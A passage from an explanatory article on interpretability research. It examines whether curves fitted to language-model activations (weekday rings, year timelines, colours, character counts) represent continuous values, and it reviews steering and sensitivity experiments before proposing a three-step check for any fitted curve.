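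The small network supports the point about definitions, but the warning still applies when a method chooses directions for their effect on the output. Modell fitted the curve to years, and Engels and colleagues fitted circles to days, so neither search could favor an unused route just for changing the answer. Feucht and colleagues did search for directions that change the answer, but their neuron experiment helps address the warning because switching off a neuron that normally does nothing would not lower accuracy.

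### When a mapping fits any network

Alignment search usually looks for flat subspaces, but a model could store information in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if an analyst allows any reversible mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. One assumption is that no two inputs give the same activation. A flexible enough mapping can therefore identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would answer after an intervention, and output an activation that produces that answer. The mapping, rather than the network, would be supplying the algorithm, just as a probe can supply a map of the world.

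The experiments used a task like the one with Mary and John and tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Nonlinear mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear mappings followed the model's progress more closely and came near a perfect score only after full training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may itself learn part of the task.

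A high score also doesn't rule out other algorithms. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that several algorithms can align with the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that analysts usually estimate the accuracy from a random sample of inputs because there are too many to check them all.

The proof guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear mapping failed. They consider generalisation an important part of the answer, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. They suggest using only linear mappings when analysts have reason to think that a feature is linear.

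This advice still allows for circles and curves. A linear mapping can isolate a circle, which lies in a plane, or a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Feucht and colleagues stayed within this limit, using at most 16 directions for each variable. They also learned the directions for months and for plain sums separately, and trained neither set to work on the other task. The patch that turned 6 + 8 into February therefore tested a combination that wasn't used in the search.

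## Checking the values between the known ones

The experiments on the weekday circle moved an activation from one day's point to another's. A curve drawn through the seven points also passes through places that match no day, such as halfway between Monday and Tuesday. An activation there might represent midnight, doubt about which of the two days the text means, or nothing. The curve can't show which, because the fitting method produced all of it except the seven points.

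### What a continuous curve requires

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that points all along a fitted curve correspond to meaningful values of the concept. For this to be true, natural inputs must produce activations along the curve between the known values, and an activation there must make the model behave as if the concept had an intermediate value.

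A mixture of two values can look like an intermediate one. Suppose an analyst steers a model halfway between 10 and 30 degrees and asks what to wear. If the model treats the activation as 20 degrees, it should recommend a light jacket. If it treats the activation as a mixture, it might recommend a coat half the time and shorts the other half. Either way, its answers could change smoothly as the analyst moves along the curve.

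### The case for continuity

Modell and colleagues offer a theory of why positions on a curve might be meaningful. They define a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, and assume a continuous, one-to-one match between values and activations. Seven separate values would give only seven points, so the theory predicts a full ring for weekdays only if the concept includes the times between them.

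Their second assumption concerns distance. Scale the activations to length 1 and suppose that, for nearby values z and z′, their cosine similarity is a decreasing function g of the squared concept distance d². Since any activation has a similarity of 1 with itself, g(0) = 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for a short step

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

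Each short step on the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the concept. The same factor applies to a path of any length, because the path's length is the sum of its steps. If one year covers a length of 0.1 along the curve, ten years cover a length of 1, wherever in the century they fall.

Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's activations for the years of the twentieth century. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent ones were too far apart. Distances along the curve matched the concept well (a correlation of 0.99) once the researchers measured each year by log(2019 − year); GPT-2 was released in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after the ordinary one had failed, which makes the good fit less impressive. For dates of the year, in a different model,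 ordinary calendar distance also worked well (a correlation of 0.97).

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from interventions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and saved the activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days and for everything else combined.

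They then steered the model from one day to another through 50 points, either along the first curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order. The straight line cut across the middle of the ring, and probability jumped between days that are not neighbours or went to unrelated words. To measure how natural each output was, they calculated its distance from the closest point on the output curve. The distance between sets of probabilities p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 if they are identical.

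| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, steering along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched in reverse, looking for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve, and got a similar result. For weekdays, the path they found resembled the activation curve (R² = 0.77) more than a straight line did (R² = 0.42).

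This is good evidence that the curve is a better route from Monday to Thursday than a straight line, but much weaker evidence about the stretch between Monday and Tuesday. The output curve also runs through seven averages, so between two days the standard for a natural output is itself an interpolation. The high correlation for weekdays is unsurprising, since distances around any two evenly spaced loops with the same order correlate perfectly. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, describes a step along the output curve as shifting probability from one weekday to its neighbour. This produces a mixture of two answers, and the model has no way to express a time between them in this task.

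### Sensitivity around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but steered much earlier, at layer 2, where the model has only just read the day. They used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. Questions that ask for a weekday might force the model to settle on one, whereas weekday names had only about 2% of the probability at the end of these sentences. If a is the original activation, c the average for the sentence's own day and σ(u) the target point on the curve, the steered activation is

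a + σ(u) − c.

As the target moved around the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The researchers found the same contrast with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, so the choice of layer, more than the choice of sentence, explains why the earlier result looked continuous. Changes made at layer 28 pass through only a few more layers, so the model has little opportunity to pull an in-between activation towards one day.

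They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much the activation at the end of the sentence in layer 28 changes after a tiny change at the weekday in layer 2. Earlier research had found that natural activations tend to be in regions of low sensitivity. Around the ring, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

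| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong along the ring but modest over all directions, and GPT-2 XL hardly shows it except along the ring. It may also be less specific to weekdays than it looks. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found a barrier of high sensitivity between pairs of activations from randomly chosen pieces of text, but not between artificial activations with similar statistics. If most pairs of natural activations have a barrier between them, finding one between Monday and Tuesday is weak evidence that the concept comes in seven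 separate values. Repeating the measurement on a concept with real intermediate values would provide a useful comparison.

### Clock times and doubt

In their other tests, which are more convincing, Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs to Llama-3.1-8B that might fill the gaps. Time of day was the obvious candidate, given what Engels and colleagues had seen with phrases such as "very early on Monday". Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}".

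If the weekday ring represented time continuously, midnight would lie about 26 degrees from noon. No clock time caused a shift of more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Early hours did shift towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. However, phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. The model does represent the hour, but mostly along a direction almost perpendicular to the weekday plane, with 99.8% of the variation between hours outside that plane.

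Steering confirmed this. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. If the ring worked as a continuous seven-day clock, this would shift the time by up to twelve hours, but the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in the off-ring direction that separates late from early made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the size of the push doesn't explain why moving along the ring had so little effect.

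The second candidate was doubt about the day. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the researchers varied how strongly the words favoured each day and recorded the activation at the full stop. Activations stayed close to one day's spoke or the other's. They moved towards the centre as the sentence became more evenly balanced, and at an even split their average distance from the centre was 21–27% shorter than for a definite day. The average of all the activations for an evenly balanced sentence would have fallen between the two spokes, where there were few activations.

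The pattern held for five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages. It was clearest for pairs of days two or three days apart. The two groups of activations did not separate cleanly for neighbouring days, so this test is weakest for values between days such as Monday and Tuesday.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and plotted the rest. At first, the gaps between days looked well filled, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

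Much of this scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. Suppose Monday is normally at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A context that adds (−0.19, 0.39) puts Monday at (0.81, 0.39), halfway between the two normal positions. But the same context moves Tuesday to (0.43, 1.17), so the distance between the two days is unchanged. To remove such shifts, the researchers replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven clusters.

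Subtracting the average would not have hidden a real movement around the ring, because rotating all seven points about their centre doesn't change their average. However, the test misses phrases like "Monday night", where the time of day comes after the name of the day. Llama processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect "night". Someone looking for intermediate values in such phrases would have to examine the activation at a later token, where the ring is much smaller.

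Gupta and colleagues caution that they studied only one concept, which may be unusually likely to form separate clusters because people name only seven days. The weekday words also contribute to the sensitivity pattern. When the researchers excluded these words from the output, the effect shrank but seven peaks remained, and the words that followed the pattern most regularly were unrelated to weekdays. They add that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. A different curve through the same seven points might also give different results between them.

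The days are in calendar order around the circle, as co-occurrence in text would predict, and the model uses their positions to identify the day. These findings therefore don't imply that the circle is "spurious or meaningless", but the label for the angle has to change from "time of the week" to "day of the week".

### Colours, temperatures and character counts

Colours and temperatures have real values between any two named ones. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1-8B between average activations for such concepts, its descriptions of temperatures and its names for colour codes changed smoothly. This fits the continuity assumption better than the weekday result does, because "lukewarm" is a sensible answer between cold and hot. Smooth changes in probability could still come from a mixture, though, unless the intermediate word becomes more likely than it is at either end.

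Colour is also less continuous in language than in light. According to *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), hues form an unbroken loop in models that process images and text, but the shades people call green crowd together. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, compared colour similarities in six models with a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. The scores reached only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. An analyst should therefore check a colour curve for gaps too, particularly near the boundaries between colour names.

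Character counts are the best example of a well-filled curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Ten learned features cover overlapping ranges of the curve, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, and two are active at once for most counts.

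Character counts, like weekdays, have separate values. But a probe's typical error was about 5 characters, five times the gap between neighbouring counts, which suggests that their activations overlap heavily. By contrast, the scatter in the weekday clusters was only about a quarter of the distance between days.

The model's behaviour also depends on the position along this curve. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the limit was 50, so "aluminum." (ten characters with its space) didn't fit. When the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts, this changed whether the model started a new line. Each replacement was the average for a count that occurs in text, so the experiment used no interpolated points. The model needs the count to judge whether a word fits, but it doesn't have to name it.

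Llama-3.1-8B has a similar curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained this model to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the outputs. Inserting the ideal positions into the original model did not produce the same improvement, so the training must have changed something besides the curve.

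### A check for any fitted curve

Researchers can test a fitted curve between its known points in three steps. The first is to name inputs that should fall between the known values. For a temperature curve fitted to sentences that mention 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, these could be the same sentences with 11 to 19 degrees. If nobody can think of such inputs, the line between the points is only a visual aid.

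The next step is to run these inputs through the model, subtract each sentence's average activation over all the temperatures, and plot each input's position along the curve against its true value. The plot rises steadily if the representation is continuous, and in steps if it consists of separate states, with 11 to 14 near 10 and 16 to 19 near 20. The plot should show individual inputs, because averages can fall where there are no activations.

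The last step is to steer the model to an intermediate point in an early layer and ask it a question whose answer depends on the temperature, but not for the temperature itself. The analyst compares the answer with the one the model gives when the text states the intermediate value, and with an equal mixture of its answers for the values on either side. If 20 degrees is left out of the fit, the results might look like this.

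| Answer | Text says 20 degrees | Mixture of 10 and 30 | Steered to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Light jacket | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Shorts | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The steered answer is 0.01 from the real one and 0.25 from the mixture, using the same distance measure as Wurgaft and colleagues, so this curve passes. If the real answer and the mixture are nearly the same, the analyst needs a different question to distinguish them. An equally large push away from the curve should also have a different effect, as it did for the predicted hours.

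A concept that passes other tests still needs this one. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a concept was readable, whether it had a definite shape, whether that shape was specific to it, and whether it affected the output. Only 46 of their 1,330 cases passed all four tests, and none of the tests moved an activation along the shape. Modell's curve for release years has works throughout its range, so it has no gap like those between weekdays. But the method favours smooth curves, so the second step is worth running on the individual works before anyone calls the model's timeline continuous.
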